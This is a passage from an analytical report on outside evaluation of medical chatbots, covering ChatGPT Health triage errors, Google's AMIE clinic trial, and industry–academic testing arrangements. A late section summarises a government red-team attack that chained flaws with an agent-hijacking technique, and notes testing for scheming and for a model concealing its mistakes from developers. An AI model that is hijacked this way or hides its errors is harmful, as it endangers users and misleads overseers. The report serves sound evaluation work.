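Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The test results showed slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which can mean that a patient is no longer breathing well enough. ChatGPT Health identified this sign but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. It also identified the ketoacidosis, but in five answers it gave the patient's stable condition as a reason to wait. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider even mild ketoacidosis an emergency by definition.

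The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 answers. Adding these answers to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

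They concluded that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is likely to develop. This conclusion describes the results better than the 52% figure does, though most of the evidence for it comes from one asthma patient.

### Why 64 answers carry the information of about five

The 52% is also less precise than the number of answers suggests. The 16 variants of an asthma vignette differ only in the patient's race and sex and in a sentence or two about other people's opinions or practical obstacles. A chatbot that gets one of them wrong will probably get most of the others wrong too, so each extra variant adds little information about emergencies in general.

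Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of answers per vignette and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same vignette. The formula shows how much larger the variance of an average becomes when the answers are related. Each answer contributes its own variance, plus a share *r* of that variance for each of the *m* − 1 other answers to the same vignette. If *r* is 0, the design effect is 1 and every answer counts in full. If *r* is 1, the design effect is *m*, and 16 answers count as one.

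With *m* = 16 and an assumed *r* of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13, so the 64 answers carry about as much information as 64 / 13, or about five, answers to unrelated cases. The true value of *r* is uncertain. A standard estimate from the four counts in the table gives about 0.6, which would make the 64 answers equivalent to about six.

If the 64 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 52% would run from about 39% to 64%. With five independent answers, it runs from roughly 7% to 96%. Even that range assumes the researchers drew their vignettes at random from all emergencies, which they did not.

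Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, which used 112 vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. The chatbots, which did not include ChatGPT Health, under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 answers about emergencies, or 5.5%. The researchers allowed for the repeated use of the same cases and gave an interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. Treating the answers as independent would have produced a misleadingly narrow interval of about 3% to 8%.

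The asthma answers still matter, because a product that gives the same patient unsafe advice 28 times out of 32 has a fault that the company can reproduce and repair. Evaluators need many different patients only to estimate how common such faults are.

### The suicide warning that blood tests switched off

When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT can show a banner that reads "Help is available" and links to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One of the Mount Sinai vignettes described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal blood results, which had no bearing on the danger.

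A reviewer thought this might be the most serious failure in the study and asked for more cases. The researchers wrote five more scenarios, bringing the total to seven, with 14 vignettes. The banner never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes and appeared in only 41 of 224 answers overall. Blood results did not always suppress it. In a scenario about a patient whose antidepressants had failed, the banner appeared in 16 of 16 answers with test results and 7 of 16 without.

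In Mount Sinai's announcement, Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said the warning banners were inverted relative to risk, appearing more reliably for lower-risk patients than for those who said how they might harm themselves. The evidence for this pattern is weak. The banner appeared in 17% of answers about patients who had a method in mind and 24% of those about patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, all the banners came from a single scenario. The researchers also told reviewers they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and clinical severity.

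The evidence supports calling the warnings unpredictable, which is a serious fault in a safeguard. The written advice was more consistent. In the overdose case, all 32 answers from ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as safe. But someone in a crisis may need a phone number immediately, and a few dozen messages were enough to show that the product did not reliably provide one.

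### Reassuring friends, race and gender

Anchoring is the habit of relying too heavily on one piece of information, such as a friend's remark that the symptoms are nothing serious. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, 13.3% of answers moved to a different level of urgency when such a remark was included, up from 3.3% without one. The paper also reports an odds ratio of 11.7, which compares odds within the same vignette and does not mean that shifts became 11.7 times as common.

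Several details make this effect less worrying. Some of the remarks were reassuring and others raised a false alarm, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In vignettes with one right answer, the remarks made no significant difference.

Race and gender had no significant effect either. In a paired comparison like those that Zack and colleagues ran on GPT-4, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 17.0% of its answers about Black patients and 14.3% of its answers about White patients. The figures for women and men were also 17.0% and 14.3%. However, the results are compatible with a racial gap of between about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour and 14 points against them. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also write that ChatGPT Health showed resistance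 to demographic bias, which such a wide range doesn't support. If the two patients in a pair got different results 10% of the time, the researchers would have needed about 1,100 pairs to detect a gap of 2.7 points reliably, but they had 112.

In the ketoacidosis vignette with test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight White patients. This sample is too small to show that race affected triage, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 28% of the time even if race made no difference. Repeating the case a few hundred times could show whether the difference was real. The messages also stated race only for Black patients, so the test compared them with patients whose race was not stated.

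### What the reviewers and OpenAI objected to

Nature Medicine published comments from its three anonymous reviewers, along with replies from Ramaswamy and colleagues. One reviewer doubted that tidy vignettes resemble what consumers write, and expected people in a real emergency to call an ambulance instead of consulting a chatbot. The researchers replied that some people would ask the chatbot anyway, and that HealthBench also uses invented conversations, which OpenAI developed from situations listed by 262 physicians. They also argued that incomplete messages from real patients would probably cause more errors, but they did not test this.

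Another reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies and to forcing the chatbot to choose a letter. After the researchers revised the paper, the same reviewer noted that the emergencies still covered only two conditions and that 960 messages were not really 960 tests if the variants hardly changed the answers. The researchers agreed with both points.

Review improved the paper considerably. It led the researchers to add the textbook emergencies and most of the suicide scenarios, describe their work as a stress test, and drop the original title, which began "The jagged edge of ChatGPT Health". OpenAI might have changed the model by the time they ran the extra tests on January 27. The abstract still gives the 52% figure without mentioning that it comes from four vignettes, and news outlets repeated it without that detail.

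OpenAI said it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". OpenAI also told Medical Economics that it had designed the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

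This is a reasonable objection to the triage results, and OpenAI was in the best position to support it with evidence. It could have tested the asthma case in full conversations and published how often the advice changed. The objection is weaker for the suicide warning, because a person in danger may send only one message.

### How much the answer format matters

Researchers in Australia ran two studies to test whether the format had caused the errors (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*). ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested other models through APIs. Their results show how the format affects such models, but not how ChatGPT Health would have answered in a different format.

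A study with 17 new scenarios tested five models with either the Mount Sinai instructions or a message like one a patient might write, which the models could answer freely. The models were right 63.6% of the time with the strict instructions and 70.1% with the natural messages. For one asthma case, the researchers changed only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in prose. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to 25 of 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

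These results seemed to support OpenAI, but the scenarios were new, and the ketoacidosis case was much more obvious than Mount Sinai's. The researchers therefore also ran a replication with the 60 original vignettes, leaving out the variations in race, sex, remarks and obstacles. Six models answered in four formats. A physician checked that the rewritten messages kept the originals' facts and urgency.

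| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mount Sinai's form | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, when the models answered natural messages in prose, they scored about three points lower than with the original prompt and under-triaged the emergencies three times as often. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had claimed in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but they withdrew that claim.

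Much of the change in the emergency results came from converting prose answers into lettered options. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six tested models, also graded the prose answers by assigning each to one of four options. They assigned every answer counted as under-triage to "within 24 to 48 hours", although these answers typically told the patient to be seen that same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The four-point scale has no option for "today", so this advice counted as an error. When the tested models had to give a single letter for the same message, they chose the emergency department every time.

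The models may also have given different advice in the two formats, since the researchers collected new answers for each. The emergency percentages are based on the same four vignettes as Mount Sinai's, so they are just as imprecise. Still, the replication shows that changing the answer format can change the measured rate by tens of percentage points.

About 60% of the prose answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included a question for the patient. In real use, the patient could reply and the advice might change. Neither team tested models in conversations with scripted replies, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend so that every model receives the same facts if it requests them.

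Clinicians also disagreed about the standard. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay treatment for these patients. But the physician who audited the replication did not accept that sending the asthma patient to the emergency department was the only defensible advice. If that physician is right, up to 28 of the 33 errors in the headline figure are open to dispute.

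The format does not fully explain the results. Given Mount Sinai's exact prompt about the asthma patient with test results, all six models in the replication chose the emergency department both times they answered. ChatGPT Health chose a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours for the same message, and in 13 of the 16 variants. This suggests that the difference came from the model behind ChatGPT Health or from how OpenAI had set it up. Across the original versions of all 60 vignettes, though, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0%, close to the other models' average.

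### What OpenAI disclosed before the July launch

By the time of the general launch, OpenAI had changed both the models and the product. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the special section. The company therefore let ordinary ChatGPT conversations draw on connected medical information with the user's permission. It named GPT-5.5 Instant as the model for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users. Mount Sinai's results from January may not apply to either model.

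The announcement says that physicians "extensively tested" the new version before release, including with connected health data. It does not say how many physicians took part, which cases they used, how often the answers were unsafe or whether anyone outside the company chose the questions.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) had given more detail about the underlying model. For the comparison it describes, physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with the models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in total. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of both the physicians and older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs.

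This is better evidence than a benchmark score alone, because it compares the model with what a patient might otherwise get. But OpenAI designed the comparison and selected the conversations. Representative conversations also include few emergencies, so a model can do well on them and still mishandle a worsening asthma attack.

OpenAI also reported that the rate of health answers with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, readers cannot tell how many answers are still wrong. A check for factual errors can also miss bad triage. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health could correctly state that the patient was speaking in full sentences and still give unsafe advice.

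Just before the launch, between July 1 and 15, Xiao, Liao and colleagues happened to test a closely related system, the ordinary version of ChatGPT-5.5. For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), the outside team asked it 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. The model answered in prose, and two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Their five-level scale included same-day assessment, which Mount Sinai's scale lacked.

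The physicians judged 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's first answers clinically acceptable and found major safety errors in 3.3%. The model under-triaged 4.7% of all questions and 4 of the 50 high-risk ones (8.0%). Those 50 questions were all different, so the high-risk rate is much more informative than one based on four vignettes.

The result suggests that newer models handle breathing emergencies better than ChatGPT Health did in January, but the questions and grading were different, so it does not prove this. Xiao and colleagues also switched off memory and connected no medical records, so they did not test the main new feature of the July product. Frontiers in Medicine published their paper on November 4, more than three months after OpenAI launched that product to the public.

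### What earlier outside access could have settled

Mount Sinai's main test took three days and used only the ordinary website. If OpenAI had given the researchers an account in December 2025, they could have run the test before the first patient used ChatGPT Health. The limited release left OpenAI five months to act on the published findings before the general launch, which is much better than releasing a product to everyone at once. But the early users were real patients, and the product that outsiders tested in January differed from the one OpenAI launched in July.

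The suicide warning would have been the easiest problem to resolve. Researchers sent the same patient's message with and without normal blood results and found that the warning was unreliable. OpenAI could have fixed it and let them repeat the test before launch.

Estimating how often the product misses emergencies would have required more varied cases, but not more messages. Sending about 100 different emergencies once each would take about a tenth of the messages Mount Sinai sent and give a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 10 percentage points. OpenAI's physicians and outside clinicians could have agreed beforehand on the right advice for each case, including whether "today" was soon enough for the patient with asthma.

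The two sides could also have tested OpenAI's main objection before anyone had a result to defend. The evaluators could have run the same cases in three formats, one requiring the model to answer with a letter, one letting it answer freely, and one using a scripted conversation. If ChatGPT Health asked the asthma patient the right questions and then recommended emergency care, OpenAI would have had evidence for its claim that a single message misrepresents the product. If it still advised waiting, the company would have known that the format did not cause the error. The evaluators could then have repeated the test, with some new cases, on the models OpenAI chose for July.

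Only a study of real patients could show whether they follow the advice and are better off for it.

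## Google's AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess: a joint hospital study before release

A supervised trial in a clinic can show how a chatbot performs with real patients before its public release. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, ran one to test AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an experimental chatbot that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses.

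Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) described the trial in a March preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. The Lancet published the final version in October, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The results cover 98 patients who talked to AMIE and then saw a clinician. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds. This is encouraging for a first trial, but with so few patients, serious problems could still occur in up to about 3% of conversations. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

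### How patients joined the study

The study took place between April and November 2025 at the hospital's primary care practice, which has about 40,000 patients. A research coordinator searched each day's urgent appointments for adults with a single new complaint. Clinic staff had already decided these patients did not need emergency care. Patients also had to speak English as their primary language, use the clinic's online portal, and own a laptop or desktop computer so they could share their screen. The researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies because of the hospital's ethics rules, and mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for these in simulations.

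The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits in this period, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers raised the payment per session from $25 to $50. In the end, 114 patients began a session and 100 finished it. Two of those 100 did not have their appointment, which left 98 for the analysis.

Of the 14 patients who began but did not finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and five had their sessions ended by system failures. The other two wanted help with a pregnancy and a mental health problem, although they had booked their visits for different reasons. Such patients would also use a public chatbot, and clinic staff might not be there to send them elsewhere.

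The researchers started with a pilot of ten patients. They then paused recruitment while hospital staff read the transcripts and checked that the supervision worked.

### What AMIE asked, and who was watching

Google built AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that developers could already use, and gave it no extra medical training. Detailed instructions led it through five phases:

1. It greeted the patient and asked for basic details and the main complaint.
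2. It asked about symptoms and medical history, choosing each question according to the diagnoses it was considering and the information it lacked.
3. It tested its leading explanations with further questions, then summarised the case so that the patient could correct it.
4. It presented possible diagnoses and, if the patient wanted them, next steps to discuss with a clinician.
5. It answered remaining questions until the patient ended the chat.

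Patients typed their answers at home, up to five days before the appointment. Seven physicians from the hospital took turns watching the shared screen over a video call, with camera and microphone off. They had instructions to interrupt if the patient asked to stop, or if they saw an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, serious distress caused by the chatbot, or potential for clinical harm.

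After the chat, the same physician spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected any errors. This protected patients from bad advice but prevented the researchers from learning what patients would have done if they had heard only from AMIE.

### What the clinicians saw, and how the researchers judged AMIE

The patient then saw a different clinician, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, but neither the patient nor the clinician saw it. The researchers kept it for a later comparison.

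Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians read each patient's medical record and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's list. Two of them then checked whether that diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on the list.

Eight physicians also rated the conversations and compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians. Three of them assessed each case, and the study used the middle rating. To hide which plan came from AMIE, the researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and used Gemini to put the plans into a common format.

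This disguise only partly worked. The raters made a guess about the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases), compared with the 50% expected by chance. A rater who recognises AMIE's style may judge its plan more generously or more harshly, and the study cannot show which.

### What happened in the 98 cases

No conversation met the criteria for a safety stop. But supervisors caught one hallucination and provided clinical clarification in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. The preprint had reported only three remarks by supervisors to patients. The counts may differ because the final version uses a broader definition of a correction.

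The preprint does describe those three occasions. In one, AMIE said a patient's surgery was still to come when it had already taken place. In another, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. In the third, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The last two concerned the kind of judgement that ChatGPT Health got wrong in the Mount Sinai tests. Neither patient came to harm, but a patient using a public chatbot at home would have had no supervising physician.

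AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and its first seven in 90%. The seven-suggestion measure is the least demanding because a longer list is more likely to contain the answer. A longer list may also give the patient more to worry about.

These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it usually rested on a clinician's judgement. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before the visit, which may have influenced them. The physicians who reviewed the records had not seen the list, but they relied on notes by people who had. AMIE's accuracy was still high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, though somewhat lower than in the others.

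The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. They judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. Because the clinicians could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, the comparison does not show which would do better with the same information.

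Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits and had read AMIE's transcript before 44 of those 60. They found it helpful for preparing in 33 of the 44 visits and thought it might have changed their approach in 25, as Digital Trends reported in *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future*. Clinicians who liked the idea of using AMIE may have been more likely to read the transcript and return the survey. One clinician rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed lymphoma, a cancer, as a possibility and the patient had become anxious.

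Patients gave AMIE high marks for politeness, listening and explaining, but fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Physicians rated AMIE higher than patients did on all four questions that both groups answered, including whether it showed empathy. Patients' ratings also tended to be lower than those of the actors who played patients in Google's earlier simulations. A company that tests its chatbot only on actors, or asks only physicians to grade it, may therefore overestimate how much real patients will trust it.

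### What the study cannot show without a comparison group

Every patient in the study used AMIE, so nobody knows how the same visits would have gone without it. Clinicians found the transcript useful, but an ordinary questionnaire might have helped them just as much. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but they had also just spoken to a physician, who may have reassured them. Patients also knew that someone was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge AMIE with claims they had read online.

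Researchers could test whether AMIE improves care by randomly assigning patients to AMIE or an ordinary questionnaire, but the trial would have to be much larger than this study. If clinicians misdiagnosed 10% of patients without AMIE and 8% with it, detecting the improvement would take about 3,300 patients in each group, according to the formula for unpaired groups in the account of GPT-4 above. The total of 6,600 is more than four times the number of urgent visits the clinic scheduled during the study.

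The researchers do not claim to have shown such an improvement. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, said in a press release quoted by TechTarget that AI tools must prove safe and acceptable in real care before anyone tests whether they reduce workloads. That order is sensible, since it would be hard to justify giving a chatbot to thousands of patients before trying it with a hundred. The Lancet paper states that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

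Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, welcomed the use of real patients but told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe AMIE would be without such close supervision. She asked for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care and examine inequalities and patients' health.

### The rule of three

The absence of safety stops sounds like strong evidence of safety, but its strength depends on the number of patients. Suppose each patient has the same chance *p* of a safety stop. The chance that one patient gets through without a stop is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* unrelated patients all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

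(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 98 patients and no stops, the upper limit is 3/98, or about 3%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no stops among 98 patients would be 37%, and if it were 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 91%.

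Over a million conversations with a public product, a rate of 3% would mean 30,000 that a physician ought to stop, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 patients without a single stop. At this clinic that would take about 14 years, even if every urgent patient took part. If a physician spent half an hour on each session, supervision would take 15,000 hours.

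The rule also assumes that the product stays the same, but AMIE changed during the study. After 50 sessions it had become slow, so the researchers switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model, expecting only a minimal loss of quality. If the two versions count as separate products, each has a clean record of only about 50 conversations, and the upper limit for each is about 6%.

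The limit also does not apply to patients unlike those in the study. The clinic had screened out emergencies, and no patient later needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send an emergency patient to hospital. A varied set of written emergency cases could test this, but adding more patients of the same kind would not.

The corrections are more informative than the stops because there were some corrections but no stops. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Six out of 98 is about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%. Most of these changes may have been minor, but a hospital can use the figure to roughly estimate how often a physician would need to step in.

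### Could the study have revealed bias?

The sample was fairly diverse, but each group was small. The table applies the exact formula behind the rule of three to the approximate number of patients in each group, because the rule itself is inaccurate for very small samples.

| Patients | Number, all without a safety stop | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98 | 3% |
| White | 48 | 6% |
| Black | 25 | 11% |
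| Hispanic | 8 | 31% |
| Asian | 5 | 45% |

With 48 White and 25 Black patients, the study would have had about a 17% chance of recording no safety stops in either group even if they were needed in one in 20 conversations with Black patients and one in 100 with White patients. Diagnostic errors are easier to compare because they were more common, with AMIE's first three suggestions missing the right answer in a quarter of cases. But the study could still reliably detect only a gap of about 30 percentage points, such as 85% accuracy for one group and 55% for the other. It would almost certainly miss a gap of five points, which would still matter to patients.

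Recruitment may also have excluded people for whom AMIE works less well. People over 60 made over half of the clinic's urgent visits, but only 39% of participants were 50 or older. Patients could take part only if they had a computer and their primary language was English. Supervisors said that many participants needed help setting up the video call, and that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had more complicated medical histories.

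A larger trial would help, but paired tests like those Zack and colleagues ran on GPT-4 would test for bias more directly. With patients' consent, researchers could base the cases on real transcripts. The cases would then be closer to real conversations than textbook examples are, and the test would need no new patients.

### Who controlled the study

This was a joint study rather than an independent evaluation, by the definition used here. Alphabet funded it, and 33 of the 48 authors named in the preprint list an affiliation with Google. Several of those 33 led the study jointly with physicians from the hospital. Google staff also reviewed the manuscript in detail, according to the acknowledgements.

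The hospital had authority over the patients' safety. Its ethics committee approved the plan, and its physicians could stop any conversation. MedPath's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting* reproduces the public trial register entry, which names the hospital as lead sponsor. The lead sponsor is responsible for a study but doesn't necessarily pay for it. The researchers registered their main measures in advance, including the number and type of stopped conversations. But an ethics committee mainly protects the people in a study, and doesn't have to decide whether the study will produce enough evidence for a hospital to buy the product.

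The hospital stored the transcripts and removed details that could identify patients, then handed control of the data to Google for analysis. Google kept AMIE's code and prompts private, partly because it considers unsupervised medical use unsafe. That concern is fair, but the secrecy means that another hospital cannot repeat the study without Google's help.

All eight physicians who rated the conversations and plans also co-wrote the paper. Rodman, who was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study, helped determine the final diagnoses and score AMIE's lists against them. Nothing suggests that they graded unfairly, and the paper includes results that do not favour AMIE, such as its less practical plans and patients' doubts about its honesty. But this part of the study would have been easy to make independent, because outside physicians could have graded 98 transcripts without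 access to Google's systems.

The preprint's competing interests statement does not specify who had the final say over publication. That authority matters most when the results are bad. A favourable paper in a leading journal does not show whether the hospital could have published an unfavourable one over Google's objections.

### How OpenAI's clinical partnerships compare

OpenAI's 2025 study with Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, included a comparison group, which the AMIE study lacked. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that checked their work and warned them of possible mistakes, while others worked without it. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which the public had been using since 2024. It also advised clinicians, who could ignore a bad suggestion, whereas AMIE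 talked directly to patients.

OpenAI has also connected ChatGPT to Epic's medical records, with UCSF Health in California as a pilot partner. Clinicians can ask, for example, which screenings a patient is due for. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare* reports that OpenAI and its physician partners tested the connection on 27 clinical uses. Physicians gave 4,363 ratings and judged 99.1% of the responses safe. If that percentage refers to individual ratings, about 39 were not "safe", and a hospital would want to know whether these were spread across the uses or concentrated in one, such as summarising medications. TechTarget does not name the model version or describe a comparison with clinicians working without the tool.

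GPT-4o was already public when Penda's clinicians used it, and so was the Gemini model inside AMIE. Both studies tested a new medical use of an existing model. Such testing can keep a faulty medical product away from patients, but it cannot catch faults in the underlying model before people start asking it about their health. To catch those faults in time, a hospital would need access to the next model while the company could still change it.

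### A precedent from social media

Academics had already tried this kind of shared control with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2020 the company, then called Facebook, announced a joint study of how its platforms affected political attitudes and behaviour during that year's US presidential election (Facebook, 2020). Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 other researchers.

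Meta's agreement with the academics on its 2020 US election studies gave them more protection than the published account of the AMIE study describes. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the company did not pay them. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* recounts that Meta also said it had no authority to restrict their findings. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, served as an independent observer and reported publicly on the process.

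But Meta was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods. Its employees also analysed the raw user data, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook* from CITAP, a research centre where one of the academics worked. The academics could check the methods and results they saw, but they could not search the raw data for anything Meta's staff had not mentioned.

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, and that Meta had mostly kept its promises. But he argued that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and universities, because the researchers had "independence by permission" from Meta. A company can refuse that permission for its next study. Wagner discusses his argument in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

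The researchers' defence is that they could not have done the work without Meta. A paper from the project, quoted in beSpacific's *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, describes its unprecedented access to Meta's data and algorithms and its extensive safeguards for the integrity of the research. Meta's cooperation let the team change what people saw in their feeds and measure the effects, which no outsider could do alone. The same defence applies to AMIE, since without Google there would have been no chatbot to test. A limited study with real patients is also more useful than none.

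The hospital had one advantage over the election researchers. Google needed its permission too, because the hospital had the patients, their medical records and the physicians who could judge the answers. Before letting a company's chatbot talk to its patients, a hospital can therefore ask for a written right to publish, outside graders and a version of the model that will not change during the study, but it cannot make the company bring the next version back for testing.

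## Government institutes and embedded assessors: early access for severe risks

Companies have agreed to let two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, test new models as they come. By contrast, a hospital that tests one chatbot has no right to test the next version. The institutes mainly check whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make chemical or biological weapons. In 2026, companies also began to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who study severe risks from inside a company, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Neither arrangement was designed to catch wrong medical advice or unequal treatment, but parts of both could be adapted to do so.

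### What the government agreements cover

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release and do research with the companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

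Companies often give CAISI copies of their models with reduced safeguards or none, which helps evaluators look for dangerous capabilities. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The arrangement is voluntary. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix a fault or delay a launch.

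OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such collaboration. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the design, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites.

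The UK's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier models are. The institute has begun joint testing with its American counterpart and published the software framework it uses for evaluations. It also favours retesting a system after a significant change, such as a link to web search or further training for a particular field. That approach would have called for a new test when OpenAI connected ChatGPT to medical records, although the institute was concerned with new capabilities rather than new mistakes.

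The public learns only part of what these tests find. NIST reported the number of CAISI's evaluations but not the models tested or the results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it includes outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Secrecy makes sense when readers could learn from a report how to make a weapon, but it would be much harder to justify for a report on how a chatbot handles asthma.

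### How far errors and bias fall outside

OpenAI says CAISI's work covers cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and other national security matters. The private groups that test OpenAI's models before release have had similar briefs. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, deception, planning laboratory experiments, and hacking. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026. Two weeks after Apollo's results appeared, OpenAI launched its health features to the general public, with the same model for paying users. Its announcement mentioned no comparable outside test of the health answers.

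Testing for severe risks overlaps with testing for errors. A model that conceals its mistakes from its developer may also conceal them from a patient, so a test for deception can reveal a fault that ordinary users would encounter. But most wrong answers involve no deception. A model that mistakenly advises someone with a worsening asthma attack to wait until tomorrow would pass every test on Apollo's list.

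Industry guidance also favours using outside assessors for severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum considers third-party assessments particularly valuable for models near certain capability thresholds, and for specialised or classified subjects where a company lacks data or expertise. The lack of data or expertise would apply equally to medicine, since hospitals have patients and clinicians that AI companies lack.

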